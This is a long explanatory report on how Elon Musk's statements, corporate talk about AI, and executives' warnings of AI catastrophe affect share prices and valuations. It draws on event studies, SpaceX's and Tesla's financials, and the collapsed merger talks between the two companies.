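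A 3% abnormal return may still be due to chance. If a stock's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 3%, researchers would usually call a single day's return significant only if it reached about 6%. Averaging 36 similar events reduces the standard deviation of the average to 0.5%, so an average effect of 1% becomes detectable. A statement can therefore change the value of a $1 trillion company by 1%, or $10 billion, and the effect can still be too small to detect in a study of only a few events.

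If the period, called the event window, lasts only a few minutes, it excludes most other news but misses any later reversal. Extending it to several months catches the reversal but also takes in earnings reports, product launches and other news.

### Musk's posts about Tesla

*Social Media, Market Regulation and CEO Influence* (Cunha, Lobão and Alves, 2025) examined 3,158 of Musk's posts from 2012 to 2021, of which 943 were about Tesla. The study kept 33 that had no other Tesla post in the five days before or after, and used the previous 90 trading days to predict Tesla's normal return.

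| Event window | Posts with a significant abnormal return, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Day of the post | 15 |
| Day of the post and the next four trading days | 6 |
| Five trading days before to four after | 2 |

At the 10% significance level, chance alone would produce about three significant returns. On the day of the post there were 15, of which 11 were gains. The effect may have reversed within days, or other price movements may have obscured it.

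Cunha and colleagues concluded that Musk's posts did not significantly affect Tesla's price and that investors could not have traded on them for a consistent profit. The second conclusion is better supported. If a post moves the price within seconds, anyone who reads it later cannot profit, even though the post had an effect. Comparing all 621 days on which Musk posted about Tesla with other trading days did not establish whether the posts affected the price. The odds of an unusual return were about 25% higher on posting days, but the margin of error ran from 9% lower to about 70% higher.

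The sample is also a poor guide to Musk's most dramatic statements. It includes only isolated posts, so it leaves out his busiest periods, including August 2018. It also excludes replies, where Musk made several of his forecasts about AI.

*The Effect of CEO Public Behaviour on the Company's Valuation* used much more frequent price data to study Musk's public controversies between mid-October and early December 2023. It found jumps in both Tesla's price and its volatility, or how widely the price swings. In the Sorkin interview, which took place during that period, Musk forecast AI smarter than the smartest person, but he also swore at companies that had stopped advertising on X. A jump after the interview would therefore not show which remark mattered to investors.

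### "Funding secured"

At 12:48 p.m. on 7 August 2018, Musk posted that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share and had "funding secured". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, sued him the following month. The SEC's *Complaint* (2018) records that trading halted for more than an hour and a half and that Tesla closed at $379.57, up 10.98% on the day but only a little over 6% from the time of the post. A study using daily prices would therefore attribute to the post almost five percentage points of gains that came before it. A window that began a week earlier would also include a rise of more than 17% after Tesla announced its earnings.

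Scenario weighting gives a rough idea of how much traders believed Musk. The price was about $358 when he posted. Assuming it would have stayed there without a deal and risen to $420 with one, the closing price of $379.57 implies about a one-in-three chance of a deal. That afternoon Musk wrote that the deal depended only on a shareholder vote, although according to the SEC he had privately put the chance at about 50% a few days earlier. Traders added billions of dollars to Tesla's value, even though they gave the deal much lower odds than his public statement suggested.

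The prices of options, which are rights to buy a share at a fixed price, support this reading. Rosenblatt (2023), in *Elon Musk’s false ‘funding secured’ tweet caused Tesla investors ‘consequential harm’*, reported evidence from a later trial that the option to buy Tesla at $420 within a month gained almost $2 in value, while the same option lasting until January 2020 lost $22.40. The longer option was valuable because the share price might rise above $420, and a buyout at $420 would have removed that possibility.

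At the trial, an expert for the investors estimated their losses at $12 billion over ten days, as the share price jumped and then fell while doubts about the deal grew. He did not separate the true part of the post, that Musk was considering a deal, from the claim about funding, which the judge had already found false, and called the two an "interwoven bundle". The consultancy Compass Lexecon (2023), whose experts worked for Musk's side, reported that they found no proof of any damages, and the jury sided with Musk. Anyone trying to measure how one sentence of a Musk interview about AI affected a share price would have the same difficulty separating it from the rest of the interview.

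### Musk's posts about cryptocurrencies

Musk's clearest effects on prices were on cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin earns no profits, so its price depends on what buyers expect others to pay, and a celebrity's endorsement can change that expectation quickly. Blockchain Research Lab's *The Musk Effect* (2021) examined six of his Twitter activities. After he changed his profile to "#bitcoin", Bitcoin's cumulative abnormal return reached 18.99% within seven hours. After he posted "One word: Doge", Dogecoin's reached 17.31% within an hour. The other four had little or no effect, possibly because Musk was reacting to price movements that had already happened.

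Ante, the laboratory's co-founder, later extended the sample to 47 posts in *The “Musk Effect” in cryptocurrency markets* (2022) and again found effects that differed greatly from post to post. For the ten posts about Bitcoin that were not negative, the average abnormal return over two hours was 3.7%, according to his summary on the Swiss site CVJ.CH. The returns after two of them were 14.3% and 16.9%. If 3.7% is a simple average, the other eight averaged only about 0.7%.

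The reaction to the Bitcoin profile may have been reasonable. Tesla had made a large investment in Bitcoin that the public did not yet know about (Ante, Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs, 2021), so buyers who took the profile as a hint of such a purchase had guessed correctly. An executive's statement about AI could also reveal something that only insiders know, which would justify a lasting rise in the share price.

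### New names and talk about AI

During the internet boom, a company could raise its share price just by changing its name. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied companies that adopted "dotcom" names. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares had a cumulative abnormal return of about 74%. The reaction on the day of the announcement was similar whether or not a company did much business online. The researchers found no later decline, but the companies had changed their names in 1998 and 1999, before internet stocks crashed.

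*What's in a name.com?* (Lee, 2001) also found that prices and trading rose after such name changes, and rose more when the company made other strategic changes at the same time, so investors gave some weight to substance as well as to the name. The two results are compatible, since a company with little internet business may still have a serious plan to build one.

In April 2026 the shoe company Allbirds, which had agreed to sell its footwear business for $39 million, announced that it would rent out AI chips under the name NewBird AI. It had no experience in the field, according to *From wool sneakers to GPUs* (Wahba, 2026). The shares rose from $2.49 to $16.99 in a day (*Allbirds Stock Jumped 582% in One Day After Rebranding Itself*, Footwear Magazine, 2026). By 1 September they were back at about $2.50 (*The shoe company that pivoted to AI is dying*, Piancey, 2026). An event study would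 therefore measure a gain of 582% over one day but almost none if it ran until September.

Allbirds had a market value of only $21 million before the announcement, and it attracted attention because its jump was so extreme. Evidence from ordinary companies shows much smaller effects. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) studied 721 US companies outside the technology sector from 2016 to 2024. "AI washing" means exaggerating what a company is doing with AI. Li measured how much executives talked about their own AI projects on quarterly results calls with investors, then used employees' online résumés to measure how many AI staff each company actually had.

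Until 2019, companies that talked more about AI went on to hire more AI staff, but the link then weakened considerably. A later poster on Li's *AI Washing* reports that companies that talked about AI one standard deviation more than average had abnormal returns 0.2% higher over three days but 1.9% lower within a year. AI staffing one standard deviation above average had no immediate effect on the share price but came with a gain of 9.3% after twelve months.

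These are associations, and a company that can afford to hire AI specialists may be doing well for other reasons. Li controlled for profits, research spending and lasting differences between companies, which rules out some of those reasons but not all. In the 2025 paper, the later penalty fell on companies that talked about AI but did not follow up with hiring. Investors therefore seem to have reacted first to what executives said and only later to whether their companies acted on it.

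### From a higher price to more computers

A company benefits from a higher share price when it sells new shares, but it gets no money when investors trade existing ones. Suppose a company needs $20 billion for data centres. If investors value it at $200 billion before the sale, it has to give the new shareholders 9.1% of the enlarged company. If they value it at $400 billion, it has to give them 4.8%. It can also use its more valuable shares to pay employees or buy other companies.

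The spending can then help the forecast come true. In the worked example, each percentage point added to the chance of success is worth $18 billion, so $20 billion of computers would have to add at least 1.1 points to be worth buying. Bringing the business forward by a year would also add about $65 billion at a 30% chance of success.

This loop works best when the company lacks computing power, because money can buy chips and electricity within a few years but cannot reliably buy a new scientific idea. Competition weakens the loop. If a forecast raises the shares of every AI company, they can all build more data centres, and AI may arrive sooner without any of them earning a larger share of the profits. The loop can also run backwards, when falling confidence makes capital expensive and a company has to cancel the computers that a sound forecast depended on.

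Li found that on calls held in the week before a share sale, companies talked much more about AI without employing more AI staff, and their share prices responded to that talk about seven times as strongly as usual. This does not prove that executives were misleading anyone, because a company raising money for an AI project has a good reason to discuss it and might plan to spend the money on equipment instead of staff. The gain was also modest. Seven times the usual 0.2% is 1.4%, which would let a company raise the same amount by issuing about 1.4% fewer shares.

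Allbirds shows how the loop can stall. The company announced $50 million of financing together with its new plan, so the jump in its share price did not produce that money. By June it had doubled the financing to $100 million and renamed itself again, as Smartbird, but it had no customers or data centres (Constantin, 2026, *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot*). The financing far exceeded the company's market value before April, but the company had yet to turn it into an AI business.

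### Do investors already allow for Musk's optimism?

Musk's missed dates are public, so professional investors can correct for them. If he forecasts a business in nine years and they assume twelve, they use the table's $385 billion valuation rather than $541 billion. His usual optimism then doesn't affect the price, and neither does another forecast of the same kind. But investors who always add three years can still respond to a change in his forecast. If he brings a date forward by a year and they do the same, their valuation rises by 12%.

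The reaction in August 2018 supports this view, because traders thought Musk's buyout was much less likely than his posts implied. Li's study shows similar caution among professional investors. Mutual funds that specialise in AI tended to hold companies that talked about it, but this tendency disappeared when the companies did not employ AI staff over the following year. Other institutional investors reacted less strongly to empty talk.

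But cautious professionals do not always set the price. By August 2018, short sellers had bet against more than $13 billion of Tesla shares, according to the SEC, and Musk had publicly promised them the "short burn of the century". His post about a buyout still pushed the price up, and short sellers who had to buy shares back that afternoon lost money, even though the buyout never happened. The short-lived gains in Li's study suggest that some investors buy in response to such statements before others correct the price.

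None of these studies isolates the effect of an AGI forecast, and Musk's forecasts would be hard to use for this. Until June 2026 the public could not buy shares in the company that makes Grok, so most of his forecasts have no matching share price. Tesla's price was available, but it also responded to news about cars. Musk announced superintelligence on Sunday 22 November 2026, two days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and on the same day as his claim about safer driving software, so the next morning's prices would reflect all three.

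The event-study calculation can also understate the effect. If a forecast of AGI raises the share prices of AI companies in general, it raises the market index too. Suppose a forecast raises the market by 0.5% and raises a stock that normally moves twice as much as the market by 2%. The calculation predicts a 1% gain for the stock from the market's rise and attributes only the remaining 1% to the forecast.

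A better test would take dated forecasts that Musk made without any product news and compare share prices, including those of rival AI companies, a few minutes before and after each one. It would check the prices again months later to see whether any change lasted. Musk has made so few such forecasts since SpaceX began trading that even this test could detect only a large effect.

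## How much of the value of SpaceX and Tesla rests on AI still to be built?

Perhaps half of SpaceX's value and most of Tesla's rest on AI still to be built, though reasonable investors could dispute the assumptions behind these estimates. On Friday 4 December 2026, the last trading day before the two companies gave up on a merger, the stock market valued SpaceX at $1.79 trillion and Tesla at $1.62 trillion. SpaceX already has a large and fast-growing AI business, but most of its AI sales seem to come from renting computers to other companies. Tesla mainly sells cars, and its present profits would justify only a small part of its price.

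### The $28.5 trillion market

SpaceX estimates that it could compete for $28.5 trillion in yearly sales, excluding China and Russia, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of its prospectus. SpaceX calls this its total addressable market and describes it as the largest "actionable" market in human history.

| Market | SpaceX's estimate | Share of total |
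|---|---|---|
| AI applications for businesses | $22.7 trillion | 80% |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | 8% |
| AI subscriptions for consumers | $760 billion | 3% |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion | 2% |
| Starlink broadband | $870 billion | 3% |
| Starlink Mobile | $740 billion | 3% |
| Space | $370 billion | 1% |

The first four lines make up SpaceX's AI market of $26.5 trillion, or 93% of the total. Rockets, the business SpaceX started with, account for about 1%.

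AI's share is so high because SpaceX includes $22.7 trillion for business applications. That is almost a quarter of the goods and services that countries other than China and Russia produce in a year, which total about $95 trillion. Businesses worldwide spend somewhat over $1 trillion a year on software. The market could reach SpaceX's figure only if companies paid for AI to do a large part of the work they now pay people to do, which comes close to assuming AGI.

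Even if AI becomes that capable, the $28.5 trillion is the size of a whole market, not a forecast of SpaceX's sales. The figure has no date, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all claim the same market. Competition could also shrink that market by lowering prices. If AI does a $100,000 job for $10,000, the customer keeps the other $90,000, and the market for that job is a tenth of the salary. The total may also count some money twice. If a law firm pays $100 for an AI application and the application's maker spends $40 of that on renting chips, adding application sales to infrastructure sales gives $140, although the law firm spent only $100.

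SpaceX tells investors not to give such estimates "undue weight" and says that many of its plans depend on technologies that are unproven or do not exist. Its AI sales in 2025 were $3.2 billion, about 1/8,000 of the AI market it describes.

Musk has forecast that SpaceX will reach $1 trillion in revenue by 2030, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. That is only 3.5% of the addressable market, but it would require rapid growth. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX's revenue is about $58 billion a year, so it would have to slightly more than double every year until 2030.

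The plans for computing in orbit require even faster growth. SpaceX wants to launch 100 gigawatts of AI computing a year, which it says would mean carrying about a million tonnes to orbit. It launched about 7,400 tonnes from its founding to March 2026. If each Starship carried 100 tonnes, the goal would take about 10,000 launches a year, or 27 a day. SpaceX expects to launch the first computing satellites in 2028 at the earliest.

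### The AI business in SpaceX's accounts

SpaceX's AI segment includes Grok, the social network X and the company's data centres. In 2025 the segment spent about $3 for every $1 of revenue, not counting most of the cost of its new computers.

| Period | AI revenue | AI operating result | AI capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.20 billion | Loss of $6.36 billion | $12.7 billion |
| Jan to Mar 2026 | $0.82 billion | Loss of $2.47 billion | $7.7 billion |
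| Apr to June 2026 | $2.56 billion | Loss of $1.26 billion | $15.8 billion |
| July to Sept 2026 | $7.56 billion | Probably a profit | $16.4 billion |

The figures up to March come from the prospectus. Fortune (2026) gives the second-quarter revenue and loss, and another Fortune (2026) article gives that quarter's capital spending. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) gives the third-quarter revenue, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue* (2026) gives the capital spending.

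SpaceX's AI segment probably made a profit in the third quarter, but this is an inference from the company's other results. The company had operating income of $2.79 billion, of which the Connectivity segment, which includes Starlink, earned $2.37 billion. That leaves $0.42 billion for AI and rockets together. The rocket segment lost $0.66 billion in the first quarter, largely because it pays for developing Starship. If it lost about as much in the third quarter, the AI segment earned roughly $1 billion.

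SpaceX's net income was $4.4 billion, but its operating income was only $2.79 billion. At least $1.6 billion of the net income therefore came from outside ordinary operations, through items such as investment gains or tax benefits, which makes net income a poor guide to what the businesses will earn in future.

Operating profit also understates how much a company is spending when it builds quickly. When SpaceX buys a chip, the full price counts as capital spending at once, but it is deducted from operating profit gradually, over the chip's useful life. SpaceX spent about $40 billion on AI equipment in the first nine months of 2026. If that equipment lasts five years, it will add about $2 billion to costs every quarter once it is all running. Some of it was probably not yet running in the third quarter, so costs will rise and the AI segment will need more revenue to keep its profit steady.

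Gerut cites analysts' forecasts that SpaceX's capital investment will rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197.4 billion in 2028, and its debt from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029.

### The share price since the IPO

SpaceX sold shares at $135 in its June IPO, which valued the company at about $1.77 trillion. Within days the share price reached $211, which valued it at about $2.8 trillion. By early August the price had fallen by roughly half from that peak, to well below the IPO price. The Next Web reported that the stock dropped a further 11% after SpaceX's first results as a public company, which showed AI spending growing much faster than many investors had expected.

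SpaceX reported $7.56 billion of AI revenue for the third quarter, up from $813 million a year earlier and above the $6.47 billion analysts had expected. The shares rose more than 9% the next day (Rogers, 2026, *SpaceX’s AI segment now drives more than half its revenue*), but Musk had also talked about a Tesla merger on the results call, which may also have affected the price. By 4 December, SpaceX's market value was $1.79 trillion, almost exactly what the IPO price had implied.

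AI revenue was more than nine times as high in the third quarter as in the first, yet the company was worth about the same in December as at the IPO price. This suggests that buyers in June had already paid for very fast growth. They could foresee some of it because the prospectus disclosed the largest new contract.

### Renting computers to Anthropic

That contract is with Anthropic, whose models compete with Grok. SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to supply computing from about 325,000 Nvidia chips at its Colossus and Colossus II data centres. Anthropic pays a reduced fee for May and June 2026, then $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The full fee is about $3,850 a month for each chip, or a little over $5 an hour.

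Anthropic paid SpaceX $3.75 billion in the third quarter, at the full rate, which was half of SpaceX's AI revenue and about a quarter of its total revenue. The payments from July 2026 to May 2029 would come to almost $44 billion. But after the first three months either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can count on only about $3.75 billion at any time. SpaceX could also choose to cancel and take the chips back for Grok.

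Second-quarter results show most clearly what the AI segment earns without such contracts. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that cloud agreements signed in that quarter brought in $1.6 billion of the segment's $2.56 billion. Everything else, including Grok subscriptions and X's advertising, earned about $1 billion, compared with $0.8 billion in the first quarter. That growth is respectable but explains very little of the later jump to $7.56 billion.

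In the third quarter, $3.8 billion came from sources other than Anthropic. These include Google, which also rents computing capacity, as well as Grok, X and the programming tool Cursor. If Grok and X together still earned about $1 billion, they supplied 13% of the segment's revenue. EconoTimes notes that SpaceX did not disclose in its filing which industries its customers are in or how much revenue came from outside the technology sector.

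SpaceX is betting that businesses will pay for Cursor's software. In April it obtained an option to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in SpaceX shares, and it later went ahead with the purchase. It would have owed $10 billion in fees if it had not. At the end of January, Anysphere had $3.1 billion of assets, mostly cash, and $0.55 billion of liabilities. More than 95% of the price was therefore for things not on Anysphere's balance sheet, such as its technology, its staff and the profits SpaceX hopes to make from it.

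### A landlord or an AGI company?

SpaceX now calls its AI segment "Super Intelligence". Paul Kim, who heads the investment firm Simplify Asset Management, told Rogers that SpaceX had gone from "a pure hype story" to delivering results. It has delivered results, but they are mostly evidence that SpaceX is good at building data centres. It opened the first part of Colossus in 122 days and the first part of Colossus II in 91, whereas a smaller data centre on a new site normally takes about two years. That speed is valuable when AI companies are short of chips and electricity.

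This income does not depend on Grok being a good model, let alone the first AGI, because Anthropic is paying for chips to run its own models. SpaceX is succeeding in what the prospectus describes as a $2.4 trillion market for infrastructure, but there is much less evidence that it can win a large part of the $22.7 trillion market for business applications. If AI comes to do a large share of office work, the companies whose models do that work may earn most of the money, while SpaceX may earn rent on the chips they use.

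The rent is still indirect evidence of demand for AI, because Anthropic would not pay $15 billion a year for computers it expected to leave idle. Craig Moffett, an analyst quoted by EconoTimes, argues that the building programme will need customers outside the technology sector. AI companies can pay one another with investors' money for a while, but eventually other businesses have to buy enough AI to cover the cost of the chips.

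A rough calculation shows how much of SpaceX's price its present businesses could support. It multiplies the third-quarter figures by four to get a yearly rate, then applies a fairly high valuation to each business.

| Business | Yearly rate | Multiple | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity, mainly Starlink | $9.5 billion operating income | 40 | $379 billion |
| Rockets | $7.1 billion revenue | 10 | $71 billion |
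| AI | $30.2 billion revenue | 10 | $302 billion |
| Total | | | $752 billion |

The remaining $1.04 trillion, or 58% of SpaceX's value, would have to come from growth beyond what these multiples allow for. That share depends heavily on the multiples. Because Starlink's operating income has nearly doubled in a year, an investor might value it at 80 times that income, which would reduce the share to 37%. Valuing the AI business at five times its revenue, because its biggest customer can leave in three months, would raise the share to 66%. Some investors are also paying for future growth in mobile phone service and Starship, but SpaceX said in its IPO documents that most of its value would come from AI, according to The Next Web.

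### Tesla's price and its present profits

Tesla made a net profit of $3.79 billion in 2025, and its market value of $1.62 trillion was about 430 times that. Large American companies typically trade at 20 to 30 times their yearly profit, and established carmakers at around ten times or less.

At 30 times its 2025 profit, a higher multiple than most carmakers have, Tesla would be worth $114 billion, or 7% of its market value. But 2025 was a poor year. In 2022, when demand for its cars was growing much faster, Tesla earned $12.6 billion, and 30 times that is $377 billion, or 23%. So even if the car business fully recovered and was valued at the same multiple, more than three-quarters of Tesla's market value would depend on something other than cars.

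In December 2025, Morgan Stanley estimated the value of each part of Tesla separately and set a price target of $425 a share.

| Part of Tesla | Value per share | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | $55 | 13% |
| Driving software and other services for owners | $145 | 34% |
| Robotaxis | $125 | 29% |
| Energy | $40 | 9% |
| Humanoid robots | $60 | 14% |

Software, robotaxis and robots make up 78% of this total. Tesla already sells driving software and runs some driverless taxis, but the valuation relies on both becoming far larger and better.

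Optimists attribute an even larger share of Tesla's value to AI. In 2024 ARK Invest, a fund manager that owns Tesla stock, forecast a price of $2,600 a share in 2029, with almost 90% of Tesla's value coming from robotaxis. Musk wrote in September 2025 that about 80% of Tesla's value would eventually come from Optimus. These shares add up to more than 100%, so both forecasts could be right only if they apply to different years.

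Bearish analysts expect much less from the new products. In October 2025, when Tesla was trading above $400 a share, JPMorgan's target was $150. Even that target was well above what Tesla's car profits alone would support, so JPMorgan, a prominent sceptic, was still allowing for considerable growth. Analysts disagree mainly about how likely the new businesses are to succeed and how soon, which are the subjects of Musk's forecasts.

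### The profits Tesla's price requires

The valuation method from the last section also works backwards. Suppose an investor buys all of Tesla for $1.62 trillion, wants a return of 10% a year and receives no dividends. After ten years the company must be worth

$1.62 trillion × 1.10¹⁰ = $4.2 trillion

If Tesla's shares sell for 30 times yearly profit in 2036, the company must earn $140 billion that year. The table shows how much this figure changes with the two assumptions.

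| Return wanted | Profit needed at 20 times earnings | At 30 times | At 40 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% a year | $175 billion | $117 billion | $87 billion |
| 10% a year | $210 billion | $140 billion | $105 billion |
| 12% a year | $252 billion | $168 billion | $126 billion |

A profit of $140 billion is 37 times what Tesla earned in 2025. To reach it, profits would have to grow by an average of 39% a year for 11 years. That is conceivable, since Apple earned about $112 billion in its 2025 financial year, but it would make Tesla one of the most profitable companies in history. Tesla would have to earn this much for investors to get even an ordinary return of 10% a year, and more for them to get a higher one.

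If the cars and batteries earned $20 billion a year, the new products would have to earn $120 billion. If each robotaxi made $10,000 a year after all costs, that would take a fleet of 12 million, and Tesla has about 1,300. If the money came from robots instead, at a profit of $5,000 each, Tesla would have to sell 24 million a year, which is 24 times what its first robot production line is designed to make.

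### Musk's pay award

Musk's 2025 pay award uses some of the same products as targets. It has 12 steps, each worth about 1% of Tesla's shares, or roughly $20 billion at the first step. For Musk to earn a step, Tesla has to reach both a market value and an operating target. The market values rise from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion. At $8.5 trillion, the full award would be worth about $1 trillion.

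| Operating target | Required | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars delivered since Tesla began | 20 million | Roughly 10 million |
| Paid subscriptions to driving software | 10 million | 1.7 million customers |
| Robots delivered | 1 million | None to outside customers |
| Robotaxis in commercial service | 1 million | About 1,300 |
| Adjusted yearly earnings, in eight steps | $50 billion to $400 billion | About $15 billion in 2025 |

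The earnings in the last row are much higher than net profit because they are before deducting interest, tax, depreciation and share-based pay.

Musk can pair any operating target with any market value, so he could earn the first two steps without a large robotaxi fleet or a working robot if Tesla reached a value of $2.5 trillion and met its targets for cars and software subscriptions. The subscriptions Tesla sells now can count, because the definition of driving software does not require a car to drive unsupervised. The later steps are much harder because they also require Tesla to meet profit targets. Anything Musk earns vests only after seven and a half or ten years, which gives him less reason to push up the share price for a few months.

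Meeting the product targets alone would not produce the profits needed to justify Tesla's present price. A million robotaxis earning $10,000 each would make $10 billion a year. Ten million subscriptions at $99 a month, a price Tesla has charged in the United States, would bring in about $12 billion a year before costs. Selling a million robots at a $5,000 profit each would make a one-time $5 billion. The total is $27 billion, less than a fifth of the $140 billion needed. If each taxi earned $50,000 a year instead, the total would be about half of what is needed. The higher earnings targets better match the price, but Tesla would need far more than a million taxis or robots to meet them.

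### The failed merger

Committees of directors from Tesla and SpaceX had been negotiating a merger since October. On 7 December both companies announced that they had ended the talks without agreeing on price and other terms, according to their filings (Berkowitz, 2026, *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms*). The Jerusalem Post reported that a deal would have been the largest in history (*Tesla, SpaceX end merger talks over valuation deadlock plunging Tesla shares*).

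In an all-stock merger, each company's shareholders receive part of the combined company. At the market values of 4 December, Tesla's shareholders would have received 47.5% and SpaceX's 52.5%. If SpaceX had paid a 20% premium for Tesla, Tesla's shareholders would have received 52%. The committees therefore had to compare the value of Tesla's future taxis and robots with that of SpaceX's future data centres and satellites, and they could not do this from the companies' current profits.

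Dan Ives, an analyst and longtime Tesla optimist, thought Tesla's shareholders needed more than $475 a share and that SpaceX's board could not go that high. An analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *Tesla's stock slides as SpaceX merger talks are called off* (2026) said Tesla's shareholders and board probably believed the stock was worth much more than its market price. Bob Lang of the research firm Explosive Options said Tesla's shareholders were "not very realistic in their expectations" (Almazora, *SpaceX-Tesla merger talks collapse as valuation gap sinks megadeal*, 2026).

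Musk could not take part in the talks because he had a conflict of interest. He owns about 45% of SpaceX and about a fifth of Tesla, so a higher price for Tesla would have cost him money. He would have owned about 33.1% of the combined company with no premium for Tesla and about 32.0% with a 20% premium. That difference is worth nearly $40 billion at a combined value of $3.4 trillion.

Musk also could not force the deal through. He controls SpaceX, but the merger needed the votes of a majority of Tesla's outstanding shares, not just a majority of the shares voted. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall*, reports that Musk had called this "quite a high hurdle". Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank DA Davidson, said SpaceX had proposed the combination and that Tesla's committee could refuse because Musk does not control Tesla.

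Tesla's shares opened more than 12% lower on 7 December, a loss of almost $200 billion. They had risen nearly 14% after Musk confirmed the talks in October, so the fall erased almost exactly that gain (1.14 × 0.88 = 1.00). Other news affected the price in those weeks, but a good part of Tesla's value in early December seems to have rested on the hope that SpaceX would pay a premium, a hope that had little to do with whether Tesla's robots or taxis would succeed.

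SpaceX's shares rose by as much as 3.5% after the deal collapsed, then fell to about 2% below Friday's price. SpaceX's shareholders no longer had to pay the premium, which by itself should have raised the share price. But some investors may have expected the companies to be worth more together, for example because both need chips from Terafab, a factory they plan to build in Texas. They can still share the factory without merging, and Berkowitz and Ives think the talks could resume.

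## Do warnings of catastrophe raise or lower a company's value?

If investors believe a warning of catastrophe, it should lower a company's value, because the company may not survive to earn future profits. A warning can still raise the value if investors take it mainly as a sign that the product is powerful. In September 2026, talk of extinction barely moved the shares of AI companies. Chipmakers' shares fell sharply a few days later, after the heads of the leading laboratories called for slower development.

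### Doom as marketing

Critics argue that warning about AI also advertises it, because a machine able to kill everyone must be extremely powerful. This became a public dispute in September, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a gaffe or "fear marketing" for an IPO weeks away.

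Competitors make the charge too. *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (2026), a Chinese commentary published by 虎嗅网, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has compared Anthropic's marketing to building a bomb, announcing that it is about to fall on people, and selling selected customers a $100 million shelter. It argues that safety is Anthropic's main selling point and that each new warning adds to its valuation. Jensen Huang of Nvidia praised Coxon's courage but agreed that the motives behind the calls for a slowdown were mixed. Both men have motives of their own, since Altman competes with Anthropic and Huang sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold.

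Other critics point to the timing. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, noted that within two weeks around the start of June, both companies published warnings, released their most powerful models and filed confidentially to go public.

Warnings may also raise a company's value by helping it hire good researchers, even if no investor reads the warnings. According to The State of AI, Coxon joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety.

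Share prices can show whether warnings work as marketing, but not why people make them. A warning could raise a company's value without anyone intending that, or fail to raise it even if that was the aim.

### Musk's version

Musk made a different charge at the All-In summit on 15 September, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of inconsistency rather than lying. *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (澎湃新闻, 2026) reports that he wanted people to believe the companies' warnings, but found it absurd that their staff spoke of a 10% chance of destroying humanity while asking investors how many IPO shares they wanted. He compared this to a mad game of four-dimensional chess.

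The details fit Anthropic better than OpenAI. Hubinger gave the estimate as a personal view, and Altman had recently said OpenAI would not go public in 2026.

Buying the shares can also be consistent with believing the warnings. An investor who expects a 10% chance of extinction would lose everything in that case whether or not they owned Anthropic shares, so the decision depends on the other 90%. Anthropic's decision to sell them is harder to defend, because the money pays for work that the company thinks may kill people who never agreed to the risk. Anthropic could answer, as Musk does for xAI, that somebody else would build the technology anyway.

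Musk's charge applies equally to him. He was raising billions for xAI in October 2024 when he put the chance of AI going bad at 10 to 20%, as Fortune reported, and SpaceX's IPO later relied heavily on AI. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk's 4 court words just changed the AI debate* noted a similar tension in his testimony against OpenAI, in which he warned of AI's dangers while his companies maintained that their own AI was safe enough to use widely.

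A slowdown could also help Musk commercially, because xAI has fallen behind its rivals. Musk's 11 original co-founders at xAI had all left by May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). His proposal that rivals test each other's models before release could delay the leaders most. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on 12 September, Musk wrote that Amodei was right. He later explained that he agreed about the danger but not with the whole plan. Meanwhile, xAI was moving its next model, Grok 4.8, into a new stage of training.

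But Musk also has reasons to oppose a slowdown. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that Anthropic may pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing. Anthropic would need less computing if it trained fewer models. 虎嗅网 reports that Musk was among the executives who lobbied President Trump in May against an order requiring a 90-day government safety review of frontier models. Such a review would have delayed the leading AI companies, so slowing them down can't be his only motive.

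### Replies to the charge

Many of the warnings came before the companies existed. Musk warned of AI in 2014, the same year the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the same danger. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so its share price can't have been the original motive for these warnings. Money could still have been a motive, since fear of Google's AI helped OpenAI raise its first donations, including Musk's.

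Geoffrey Hinton, who has less to gain because he no longer works for an AI company, gives the same 10 to 20% estimate as Musk. Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, though that covers more than extinction. Outsiders disagree with one another far more than Musk and Amodei do, since the superforecasters' estimate was well below 1%.

Some people have made sacrifices or taken risks to speak out. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic shortly before its IPO. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. These cases are good evidence that the people who took the risk were sincere, but not that executives who stayed are.

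A pledge to give shares away is weaker evidence, because a higher share price makes the gift larger, so the donor still has a reason to want one. Deutscher (2026) reported such pledges in October, in *Elon Musk, Anthropic pledge to give away billions of dollars in shares*.

Some warnings would also make poor advertisements. Hubinger said that Anthropic, which sells itself on safety, still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Warnings also encourage regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, which would destroy much of what investors in these companies are paying for. Milder rules might help large companies by imposing costs that smaller rivals can't afford, so a company that calls for regulation is not always acting against its own interests.

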